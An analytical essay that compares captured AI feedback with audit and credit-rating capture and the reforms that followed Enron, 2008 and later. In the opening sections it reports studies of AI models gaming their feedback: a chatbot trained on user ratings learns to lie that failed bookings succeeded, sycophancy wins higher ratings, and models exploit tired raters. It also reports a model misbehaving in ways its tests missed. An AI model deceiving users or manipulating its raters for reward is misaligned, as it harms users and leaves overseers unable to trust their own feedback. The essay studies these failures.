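# Reform after scandal as a model for correcting captured AI feedback

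## Captured feedback and the two readings of reform after scandal

Developers rely on feedback to correct AI systems. People rate a chatbot's answers, outside testers examine a new model, regulators read incident reports, and the developer changes the system in response. A system's feedback channel is the route by which these judgements get back to it. A corrector is anyone who gives the judgements or acts on them, such as a rater, auditor, inspector or regulator. A system under pressure to earn good judgements can do so by improving or by influencing the people who judge it. If it influences them, its ratings can stay high while it gets worse.

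Other industries have had this weakness for much longer. Auditors, credit rating agencies and aircraft certifiers came to depend on the companies whose work they judged, and large reforms followed only after Enron's collapse, the 2008 financial crisis and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Some people find this record reassuring because somebody eventually noticed the damage and repaired it, while others find it alarming because the disaster had to come first. Which reading applies to AI depends on how AI feedback works and fails.

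### How people's judgements train a model

Developers first train a large language model to predict how a passage of text continues, which gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful or truthful. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the usual next step is to train it on good answers that people have written. After that, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. In one of the survey's examples, a rater compared two answers to the question of who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The rater preferred the second answer.

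From a large number of such choices the developer fits a separate model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The standard assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on d, the score of A minus the score of B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and if one leads by two points, the chance that the rater prefers it is about 88 percent. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

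Human ratings are no longer the only source of training signal. AI judges can replace human raters at much lower cost, and automatic checkers can score mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues treat both as complements to human ratings, because an AI judge has its own biases and a checker cannot score helpfulness or tone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes human feedback as still central to the later stages of training.

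### Proxies, and why people keep updating them

The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Developers need one because training samples far more answers than people could read. Proxies tend to leave out whatever is hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content feed whose designers can easily measure advertising revenue but find the community's well-being extremely hard to measure.

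A proxy can be accurate on average and still be a bad target. Suppose each answer's score equals its true quality plus some error. Over ordinary answers, the errors may roughly cancel out. But training searches for the highest scores, and the highest-scoring answers are disproportionately those whose scores are inflated by large errors. Training also moves the model towards kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the original comparisons, where nobody has checked the reward model. Liu and colleagues list the usual symptoms: repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people rate poorly.

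This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained models against a proxy reward model and checked the results with a stronger "gold" reward model that stood in for real preferences. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Goodhart divergence is the growing gap between a proxy and the real goal as optimization increases. Overoptimization is training past the point where raising the proxy score still improves the real result.

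The natural remedy is to update the proxy. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes how the updated model produces new answers, people label them, and the developer retrains the reward model on the new labels and then trains the language model again, for as many rounds as time and money allow. More generally, iterative correction means repeatedly updating the proxy or the system as people notice errors. There is some reason to think it works. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that overoptimization tends to shrink over successive rounds, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain assumptions, updating the proxy can keep an AI system useful where any fixed proxy would eventually do harm. But iterative correction requires the new judgements to be sound in the cases where the system has gone wrong.

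### When the error gets into the signal

Feedback capture occurs when the party being judged shapes the judgements, so that they no longer track what they are supposed to measure. Collecting more ratings will average out ordinary noise, such as raters' careless random mistakes, but it will confirm the system's errors if the system has learned which mistakes raters make.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on its users' ratings. The chatbot booked travel through a software tool that the researchers had made fail, and users could not see the failure. They tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error and were pleased when it said the booking had gone through. The chatbot behaved well almost all the time at first, but within a few rounds of retraining it had learned to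 lie about the booking. Each round used fresh feedback on its latest behaviour, as iterative correction prescribes, but made that behaviour worse because lying earned good ratings. Another language model played the users, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but provides little evidence of how often real people would be fooled.

Real people do seem to reward some of what harms them, though. The best-documented case is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their own interests. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model were about 25 percent more convinced that they had been in the right and 10 percent less willing to repair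 the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that had a marked potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up than the average conversation. Users choose whether to leave a rating, so that sample is skewed to an unknown degree, but a developer might train on this sort of data.

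Feedback can be captured without anyone intending it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that the human rater can become "the exploitable part of the reward channel". They describe people who supervise AI agents, get tired, and approve plans because the plans read smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes, training favours plans that are easy to skim, which weakens the supervision further.

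Capture can also happen through institutions. A corrector is independent to the extent that the party it judges does not control its selection, pay, access or career. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk that arises when AI evaluators earn revenue from the companies they evaluate, and compares it directly with that of credit rating agencies before 2008 and the Big Four audit firms. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulators are most likely to be captured where technology moves fast, the industry knows much more than they do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

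In AI, both the model and the company that makes it are judged. The model can capture its raters while the company captures its evaluators. Enron and Boeing are close parallels for the company but much looser ones for the model.

### The optimistic argument

Stated as premises, the hopeful reading of the historical record runs as follows.

1. A captured channel produces failures. The gap between proxy and goal widens as optimization continues, so capture cannot stay harmless for long.
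2. The failures become visible. A company goes bankrupt, a highly rated bond defaults or an aircraft crashes, and people can see it without consulting the auditor, the rating agency or the certifier.
3. People outside the channel repair it. Legislators, courts and journalists can act on what they see and restore the corrector's independence.
4. The process therefore converges: each round closes off one way of capturing the channel and leaves it sounder than before.

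The step to convergence also assumes that repairs accumulate and nobody undoes them. The argument sets no limit on how much harm each round can do. Its defenders generally expect warning shots, meaning AI failures serious enough to prompt a response but small enough to survive.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, defends the company's existing release policy with this kind of reasoning. OpenAI once pictured artificial general intelligence arriving in a sudden jump, and now sees it as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI therefore releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and builds the lessons into its successor, a practice it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI writes that "In the continuous world view, deployment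 aids rather than opposes safety." The argument depends mostly on continuity, which lets lessons transfer from one system to the next and keeps each failure only a little larger than the last.

The statement calls for mitigating risks before they fully materialize, rather than waiting for disasters. It warns that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones. It also concedes that some failures could mean "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" and that a future model's risks may become unacceptable.

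OpenAI has since reported, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that a model built for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways its tests had missed. Staff paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. This was the optimistic sequence on a small scale and without a scandal. It worked because the people directly monitoring the model's actions could also switch it off.

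### The pessimistic argument

The gloomier reading accepts the same events and draws a different lesson from them.

1. In the historical cases, effective repair came only after great damage, although the channel had been compromised well before.
2. The damage did the correcting. It supplied the information that the captured channel had failed to pass on, and it gave outsiders a reason to act.
3. Where damage stays hidden, then, nothing sets off the repair. Where damage is irreversible, the repair comes too late.
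4. Some failures of advanced AI may be hidden, irreversible or both.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, presents much of this case in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a reply to OpenAI. He agrees that iterative deployment is sensible for present systems, given proper precautions, but argues that if capabilities grow exponentially and people respond only to impacts they can already observe, they will respond too late. He also expects abrupt changes, and thinks safety methods will probably stop working at about the time failures become far more dangerous, because growing capability helps cause both. In his view, iterative deployment is a good policy only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop.

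Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, had a related worry about the burden of proof. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage read the statement as implying that a company should keep releasing models unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. That standard is especially hard to meet when the feedback channel is captured, because the evidence of danger goes missing.

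The historical record is unreliable evidence for either reading. A channel that was repaired early and quietly causes no scandal, so the famous cases make repair look later than it usually is. The record also leaves out captured channels whose failures never came to light, which makes discovery look more reliable than it is, and it cannot include a disaster that nobody survived.

### Where the two readings part

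The disagreement is about whether five conditions hold, all of which the optimistic conclusion requires. They can all hold for one kind of AI failure but not for another, so there may be no single answer for AI as a whole.

1. The failure is visible from outside the captured channel. A traveller with a false booking finds out at the airport, whatever rating she gave the chatbot. Someone whom a chatbot has talked out of an apology may never find out, and Cheng and colleagues note that personal questions have no ground truth against which a developer could check an answer. Adding a second rater helps only if that rater does not share the blind spot of the one already there.

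2. The damage is survivable. Enough has to remain, both of the people harmed and of the institutions that must respond, for a repair to be worth making. What counts is the worst failure, and a long run of mild ones is no guarantee about it.

3. Someone uncaptured has the power to act. An outside tester may see the problem and have no authority over the developer, while a regulator with authority may depend on the developer for its information. OpenAI's staff could both see and act, but they were correcting a model. Had the fault lain in the company's own incentives, they would have been judging their employer.

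4. Repair outpaces the next failure. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would fit that description. If each new system differs greatly from the last, the finished repair may apply to a system that is no longer in use.

5. The repair lasts. The motives behind capture usually survive the reform: users go on liking flattery, and evaluators go on needing revenue. If the rules loosen as memories of the failure fade, the result is a scandal-driven reform cycle, in which capture, visible failure, reform and loosening follow one another, and the next round of capture starts from much the same place as the last.

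## Auditing: from Enron to the loosening of 2026

American auditing has gone through a cycle of scandal, reform and loosening in about twenty-five years, and the loosening is now under way. A company that sells shares to the public must publish accounts and have an outside accounting firm audit them. The auditor tests samples of the company's records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts present its finances fairly. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, but the company hires and pays the auditor. Before 2002, managers usually chose the auditor who would check their own figures.

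### How the client's money affects the audit

Accounts involve a lot of judgement. Somebody has to estimate how many customers will never pay, or what a twenty-year gas contract is worth today, and honest accountants can differ widely. An auditor who insists on a cautious estimate may lose the client next year, while one who accepts a generous estimate risks a lawsuit only if the company later gets into trouble and somebody traces the trouble to that estimate.

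This can matter even when the auditor is honest. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting problems. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they had been hired by a different company that did business with it. The first group was about 30 percent more likely to approve the accounting. The exercise involved no real fees or risk of a lawsuit, so it is better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size.

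Economists reasonably answered this worry by pointing out that a big accounting firm has thousands of clients who pay for its good name, so it would be foolish to risk that name for one of them. Enron, a Houston energy trader, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, well under one percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But the partner in charge of the Enron audit made many of its judgements, and his standing in the firm depended heavily on that one client.

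Of the $52 million, $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. The consulting gave Enron's managers a less visible way to put pressure on the auditor. A company that dismisses its auditor has to report the change publicly, and investors ask why, but it can cut the auditor's consulting work without anyone outside noticing.

Andersen's partners knew the account was risky. They met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, a member of the internal group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's transactions. Enron complained about him, and in March Andersen took him off Enron matters, in effect letting the client influence the career of someone who was checking its figures.

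This does not show that consulting fees in particular spoiled the audit. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Roberta Romano (2005) reviewed the research and found that most studies detected no link between such fees and worse audits. The $25 million audit fee was worth protecting by itself. If Romano is right, the problem is mainly who hires and pays the auditor, and a ban on consulting addresses only part of it.

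### The reform that failed in 2000

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, tried to restrict auditors' consulting work before Enron fell. Consulting had grown from 13 percent of the largest accounting firms' revenue in 1981 to about half in 1999. In June 2000 the SEC, under its chair Arthur Levitt, proposed to bar auditors from selling their audit clients certain other services, including designing financial computer systems and running internal audits, a company's own checks on itself.

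Three of the five largest firms, Andersen, Deloitte and KPMG, fought the proposal, as did the profession's main association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The other two, Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers, were getting out of consulting and came to support it. Dozens of members of Congress wrote to the SEC, and Levitt recalled in his memoir *Take on the Street* (2002) that some of them threatened the agency's funding. Enron's chair, Kenneth Lay, also wrote to Levitt, praising the arrangement under which Andersen did both kinds of audit work for the company.

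The opponents had support in Congress and a real argument. They said that consulting taught auditors about a client's business and that the SEC could not point to an audit that consulting had ruined. An expert panel set up at the SEC's request had just examined 126 audits and found none that consulting had harmed and some that it had helped. This was fair evidence, but people reviewing audit files are much more likely to catch a skipped procedure than a judgement that favoured the client.

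Levitt, an outsider with authority, had seen the danger and named the remedy, but he settled for a compromise, which the SEC adopted in November 2000. Auditors could still design clients' computer systems, under conditions, and do up to 40 percent of a larger client's internal audit work. Levitt got only a requirement that companies disclose what they paid their auditors for auditing and for everything else. The public learned of the $25 million and the $27 million because Enron had to disclose them in the spring of 2001, some months before it collapsed.

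### From Enron's collapse to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them to partnerships, several of which its own finance chief ran. Sceptical investors and journalists began to question the figures early in 2001. On October 16 the company announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. In November it restated its accounts back to 1997, and on December 2 it filed for bankruptcy. Its credit rating had been investment grade until four days earlier. Staff at its auditor, Andersen, had meanwhile shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

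Even so, Enron was not enough to produce a strong law. In April 2002 the House of Representatives passed a fairly mild bill. A tougher one by Senator Paul Sarbanes cleared committee on June 18, but its passage was uncertain. A week later the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed that it had booked $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments, which greatly inflated its reported profits. The company's internal auditors had found the fraud. The Senate passed the Sarbanes bill 97 to 0 on July 15. Both houses approved a final version ten days later, with three votes against in the House and none in the Senate, and President George W. Bush signed it on July 30.

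Congress already knew what to do before the two bankruptcies, since the new law adopted most of the list that Levitt had failed to get through in 2000. The bankruptcies changed the politics. Investors had lost tens of billions of dollars, and few members of Congress still wanted to defend the accounting firms.

### What the Act repaired

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's largest change was to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and punishes violations. It replaced a system in which accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Under that system, Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. The PCAOB has five members, only two of whom may be accountants. A compulsory levy, mostly on public companies, funds it, so no audit firm can cut off its money. The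 PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and most others at least once every three years.

Congress also banned auditors from selling the companies they audit bookkeeping, financial computer systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal auditing, and management, recruitment, investment, and legal services. Tax advice stayed legal if the client's directors approved it beforehand. Audit firms could still sell the banned services to companies they did not audit, and the large firms later rebuilt big consulting businesses that way.

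The power to hire the auditor and set its pay moved from managers to the audit committee, whose members are directors who must not be managers or take other fees from the company. The committee also hears disagreements between the auditor and management. This makes the auditor more independent, but the company's money still pays for the audit, and the committee depends on managers for much of what it knows about how the audit is going.

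Finally, the Act limited individual auditors' ties to a client. The lead partner on an audit, and the second partner who reviews it, must hand over after five years; the profession's own rule had allowed seven. If someone who worked on the audit takes a top finance job at the client, the firm must give up that audit for a year. But the firm may keep a client indefinitely. In 2011 the PCAOB asked whether companies should have to change firms from time to time. The House voted by 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid the PCAOB from requiring this, and the PCAOB dropped the idea. The European Union adopted a version of the requirement in 2014.

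After all this, the client still chose and paid the auditor. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat later tested what happens when a regulator takes both powers away from the client.

### Fewer accounting tricks, more costly ones

*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008), the best-known study of the Act's effects, examines two ways managers can reach a profit target. The first is to make more optimistic estimates of accruals, the entries that account for the difference between reported profit and cash received, such as sales not yet paid for or an allowance for bad debts. The second is to change what the business does, for instance by cutting research, offering discounts to bring next year's sales into this year, or overproducing so that fixed costs are spread over more units.

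Nobody can observe manipulation directly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. For each industry and year they predicted a company's normal accruals from its size, sales growth and fixed assets:

discretionary accruals = actual accruals − predicted accruals

A large gap suggests that managers were stretching the estimates. The paper measured real manipulation in a similar way, by looking for unusually low cash flow, unusually high production costs and unusually low spending on things like research and advertising.

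Manipulation through accruals rose from 1987 until the scandals, especially in the last few years before them, and fell after the Act. Manipulation through real decisions, such as cutting the research budget, had been declining but rose after the Act. Companies that only just reached an earnings target made the same switch. So managers still wanted to hit their targets, and many seem to have moved to a method that auditors have no grounds to challenge, because such cuts are legal and the accounts report them correctly. This method may also be worse for the company, because the research never gets done, whereas an inflated estimate has to be reversed later.

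The study compares the years before and after the Act but has no comparison group of similar companies that were exempt from it, so the scandals themselves, or Andersen's fate, might have made managers and auditors more cautious. Still, the switch fits what executives say. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), about 80 percent of executives said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target.

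There is better evidence that the inspections help. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors whose clients sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and had clients with fewer signs of manipulated accruals. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the reform improved audits while it was in force. The record is therefore mixed for the optimistic argument, because reform improved the work inspectors could see but some of the misconduct moved out of their sight.

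### KPMG gets hold of the inspection plans

The PCAOB inspects only a small share of each large firm's audits. The results are evidence about the rest only if the firm does not know which audits the inspectors will pick. KPMG had been doing badly, and in 2014 inspectors raised about twice as many criticisms of its work as of its competitors'.

In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information, including which of the firm's audits the inspectors planned to examine that year. A second employee passed on more and then joined KPMG too. A third, hoping for a job there, leaked plans for 2016 and 2017. KPMG staff used the 2016 list to revisit the selected audits and improve the files before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors would then report on the repaired files, and investors would take the result as a measure of KPMG's auditing in general.

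The scheme came out in February 2017 because a KPMG partner who had been told of the new list reported it inside the firm, which then informed the regulators. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018. KPMG admitted the facts in 2019 and paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered staff cheating on training exams.

Under the Act, no audit firm paid the PCAOB or chose its inspectors, but the Act did not address the inspectors' careers. Inspectors need to understand auditing, and most of them learn it at the large firms, which also offer the better-paid jobs. The leak ran for about two years and ended because one person decided to speak up. It caused no public disaster, which counts in favour of the optimistic reading, but the inspection system did not catch it.

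### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Republicans on a House committee circulated a draft bill to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said the plan would put investors at significant risk, according to Bramwell's *PCAOB Chair 'Deeply Troubled' By GOP's Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator* (2025). The House passed the measure as part of a large budget bill. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on what such a bill may contain, struck it out, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025). In July, Williams resigned at the request of the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins.

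The SEC could change the board's direction without Congress. It appoints the members, approves the budget and rules, and, since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, can remove members at will. SEC chairs of both parties had already used this power to clear out the board, in 2017 and 2021. In January 2026 the SEC replaced four of the five members, which JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* links to Atkins's "back to basics" approach. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent a long career at Ernst & Young.

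The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, and pay fell by 52 percent for the chair and 42 percent for the other board members (King & Spalding, 2025, *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026*). The 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In *Statement on PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Atkins (2026) called the old salaries too high and the new ones closer to an ethos of public service. Enforcement activity and fines also dropped steeply in 2025 (Cox, Byrd and Rogers, 2026, *Where PCAOB Goes Next After A Year Of Uncertainty*).

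The clearest dispute over substance concerns QC 1000, the PCAOB's standard for how audit firms check the quality of their own work. It replaces rules that the AICPA wrote before the PCAOB existed and that the PCAOB adopted as a stopgap in 2003, according to the Federal Register (2024). The stopgap has lasted more than twenty years. The SEC approved QC 1000 in September 2024 by three to two. Peirce (2024), one of the dissenters, called the rate of deficient audits troublingly high and a revision warranted, but thought the PCAOB had rushed it.

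The standard originally required a firm with more than 100 public-company clients to have at least one independent outsider evaluate its judgement of its own quality controls. The PCAOB told the SEC in 2024 that independent outside oversight was "essential to driving audit quality" at such firms. In 2025 the PCAOB postponed the whole standard by a year. Lynn (2026), in *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard*, cites a Reuters report that Atkins had pushed for the delay after hearing from audit firms. In September 2026 the new board dropped the outside evaluator requirement.

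The PCAOB (2026) also relaxed other parts of the standard. A firm that finds a fault in one audit now has to look for it elsewhere only if the fault led, or could have led, to an unsupported or wrong conclusion. Firms may choose the date of their yearly self-evaluation and must keep the records for five years instead of seven. The PCAOB said it aimed to cut costs and bring the standard closer to those of other standard-setters without weakening investor protection. The SEC approved the changes on November 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*), and the standard takes effect on December 15.

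Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism over implementation burden* that Logothetis objected to more than the evaluator's cost. The audit firm would choose and pay the evaluator and could remove them, so the evaluator would have reason to keep the firm happy. Logothetis thought a real safeguard would need independent control over selection, pay and removal, which would be hard to arrange for private firms. Some firms had also had trouble finding qualified people.

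This is a good argument, and it applies just as well to auditors, whom their clients choose, pay and can dismiss. The board could equally have responded to it by making the evaluator independent. Jeffrey Mahoney, writing for members of the PCAOB's own investor advisory group, wanted to keep some form of outside challenge and said the PCAOB had overstated its cost by basing the estimate on directors' pay at very large companies. George Botic, the only member left from the old board, voted for the package but regretted losing the evaluator completely. The board had considered keeping the requirement for the five firms with more than 500 public-company clients, and Botic doubted it would have burdened them much.

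Investors are losing more of their representation inside the PCAOB, which opened an Office of the Investor Advocate in February 2023 to represent them. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in late August 2026 the PCAOB was planning to close the office within weeks as part of a wider reorganization. The PCAOB still has its group of investor advisers. Its *All Updates and News Releases* (2026) lists a meeting of the group in October and a call for new members. It also lists five new specialized enforcement units in November.

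Most of what the new board has removed dates from 2023 and 2024. The ban on consulting, the audit committees and partner rotation all remain, and even the relaxed QC 1000 replaces the profession's old standard. The board has therefore loosened the 2002 reform without undoing it. This fits Coffee's argument in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that the better-organized side regains its influence once a crisis has passed. The overseer's freedom to displease the firms it oversees has weakened more than any other part of the 2002 settlement.

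Logothetis has warned that the PCAOB could become obsolete unless it changes, and has made a new approach to inspections the top priority. Inspectors would use each firm's internal assessments to find the riskiest clients and accounts, which could mean inspecting more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could direct inspectors to the audits that most need inspection, but it would also make them more dependent on what the firms tell them, just as the outside check on the firms' self-evaluations disappears.

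The latest inspection results are already in dispute. At the four largest firms, the share of PCAOB-inspected audits with serious deficiencies was 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Ernst & Young's share fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2025. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, argues in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) that chance cannot explain the fall and that the earlier trend would have led to 14 to 17 percent. He suspects that the board, or less probably the SEC, removed findings that inspectors had proposed. The board approved all four firms' reports on the same day the previous year, but over nine weeks this time.

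Kramer concedes that this is speculation. The firms had been improving for two years, and a change in which audits the PCAOB selected could also have affected the figures. When Kramer wrote in September, the PCAOB had not yet published an analysis of the results, though it had done so by then the year before. It released a staff report on the 2025 inspections on October 22. The drafts would settle whether anyone removed findings, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act itself makes them confidential. The audit firms may show them to their clients' audit committees, and Kramer thinks Congress could demand them, but ordinary investors cannot tell whether audits got much better or inspections became more lenient.

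## Credit rating: two crises and a payment model that survived both

Enron's lenders could check the company's credit ratings as well as Andersen's audits. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, the three largest credit rating agencies, all rated Enron's debt as a fairly safe investment until the company's last days. Congress passed a law on rating agencies in 2006, partly because of Enron. It passed a much tougher one in 2010, after securities with the highest rating had helped cause a financial crisis. Both laws let borrowers keep paying the agencies for their ratings.

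### What a rating does and who pays for it

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P's scale runs from AAA down to D, for default, in about twenty steps called notches. Bonds rated BBB− or above are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or junk. The grade saves investors the work of studying each borrower. Regulators have also long let financial firms hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so a good grade can be worth money even when investors doubt it.

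Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging the companies and governments that issue the bonds. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, attribute this change partly to the photocopier, which let investors share a report without paying for it. The advantage of the issuer-pays arrangement is that everyone can see the ratings for free. But the issuer wants a high grade, and if it expects a low one it can go to another agency.

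Moody's started charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974, which allows an unusually clean comparison of the two payment models. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines bonds that both agencies rated. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

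### Enron and the law of 2006

The agencies correctly said that Enron had lied to them. They also had a reason to hesitate in its last weeks, because some of Enron's contracts let lenders demand early repayment if its rating fell too far, so a downgrade could itself bankrupt the company. Egan-Jones, a small agency that sold its ratings to investors at the time, was less hesitant, and Egan-Jones (2026) still advertises its early warnings on Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers. This suggests that the payment model affected the ratings, though an agency that rated every company harshly would also have warned early about the ones that failed.

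The Sarbanes-Oxley Act only told the SEC to study rating agencies. The SEC delivered its study in January 2003, but Congress did not pass the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act until September 2006. Ratings seem to have improved well before then. Cheng and Neamtiu, cited by Dimitrov and colleagues, found that after 2002 agencies downgraded troubled companies sooner and predicted defaults more accurately. No new law yet bound the agencies, so public criticism and the threat of regulation may have been enough to improve ratings for a time.

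Before 2006, SEC staff decided informally which agencies counted as "nationally recognized", a status that let financial firms use an agency's ratings for regulatory purposes. The Act replaced this with formal registration. It let the SEC inspect agencies and write rules on conflicts of interest, but barred it from regulating how agencies arrive at their ratings. Under the SEC's rules, agencies could keep charging issuers for ratings as long as they disclosed and managed the resulting conflict of interest.

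The SEC did ban one extreme case. An agency may not issue a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10 percent or more of its revenue in the previous year, because such a client could easily sway it. The 10 percent limit is a weak test of independence, since Enron influenced Andersen while supplying a far smaller share of its revenue.

The Act also aimed to increase competition, which may have been a mistake. Becker and Milbourn, whose work Dimitrov and colleagues build on, found that as Fitch gained market share in an industry, ratings by Moody's and S&P got worse. With more agencies, an issuer can more easily take its business elsewhere, and each agency has less future profit to lose by being lax.

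### The mortgage downgrades

To make a mortgage security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the payments in layers. The bottom layer takes the first losses, and each higher layer loses money only once those below it are gone. So the top layer can be quite safe even if many of the loans are bad, as long as the borrowers do not all default at once. The agencies' models gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices, which is when borrowers default together.

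Rating these securities also exposed the agencies to more pressure than rating ordinary companies did. A few investment banks arranged most of the deals, kept coming back with new ones, and could adjust the layers until the top one just qualified for AAA. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that structured products brought Moody's $199 million in 2000 and $887 million in 2006, when they made up 44 percent of its revenue. In 2008 SEC staff published messages from inside the agencies. One analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it," and believed her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk.

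In July 2007 Moody's and S&P began downgrading mortgage securities by the hundred. The commission found that 83 percent of those Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that rating. The first registrations under the 2006 Act date from September 24, 2007, according to the SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices*, a list of its decisions on rating agencies. The reform that followed Enron thus took effect after the next failure had started, in a product that had little to do with Enron.

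### What Dodd-Frank changed and what it did not

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 created an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC to examine every registered agency each year. It also requires agencies to report on their internal controls and publish their methods and their record of accuracy. The SEC may suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings of that class prove inaccurate. The Act also made it easier for investors to sue agencies. Agencies had usually got such cases dismissed by arguing that ratings are opinions protected as free speech. Investors now need to show only that an agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security properly.

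Two stronger measures came to nothing. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker under which a board with an investor majority would choose the agency that gave a structured product its first rating. The issuer would still have paid, but it could not have rewarded a generous agency with more business. House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with a study and told the SEC to set up a system of assigned ratings afterwards unless it found something better. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the resulting report to Congress, dated December 2012. SEC staff recommended a public discussion, which took place in 2013, but the board was never created.

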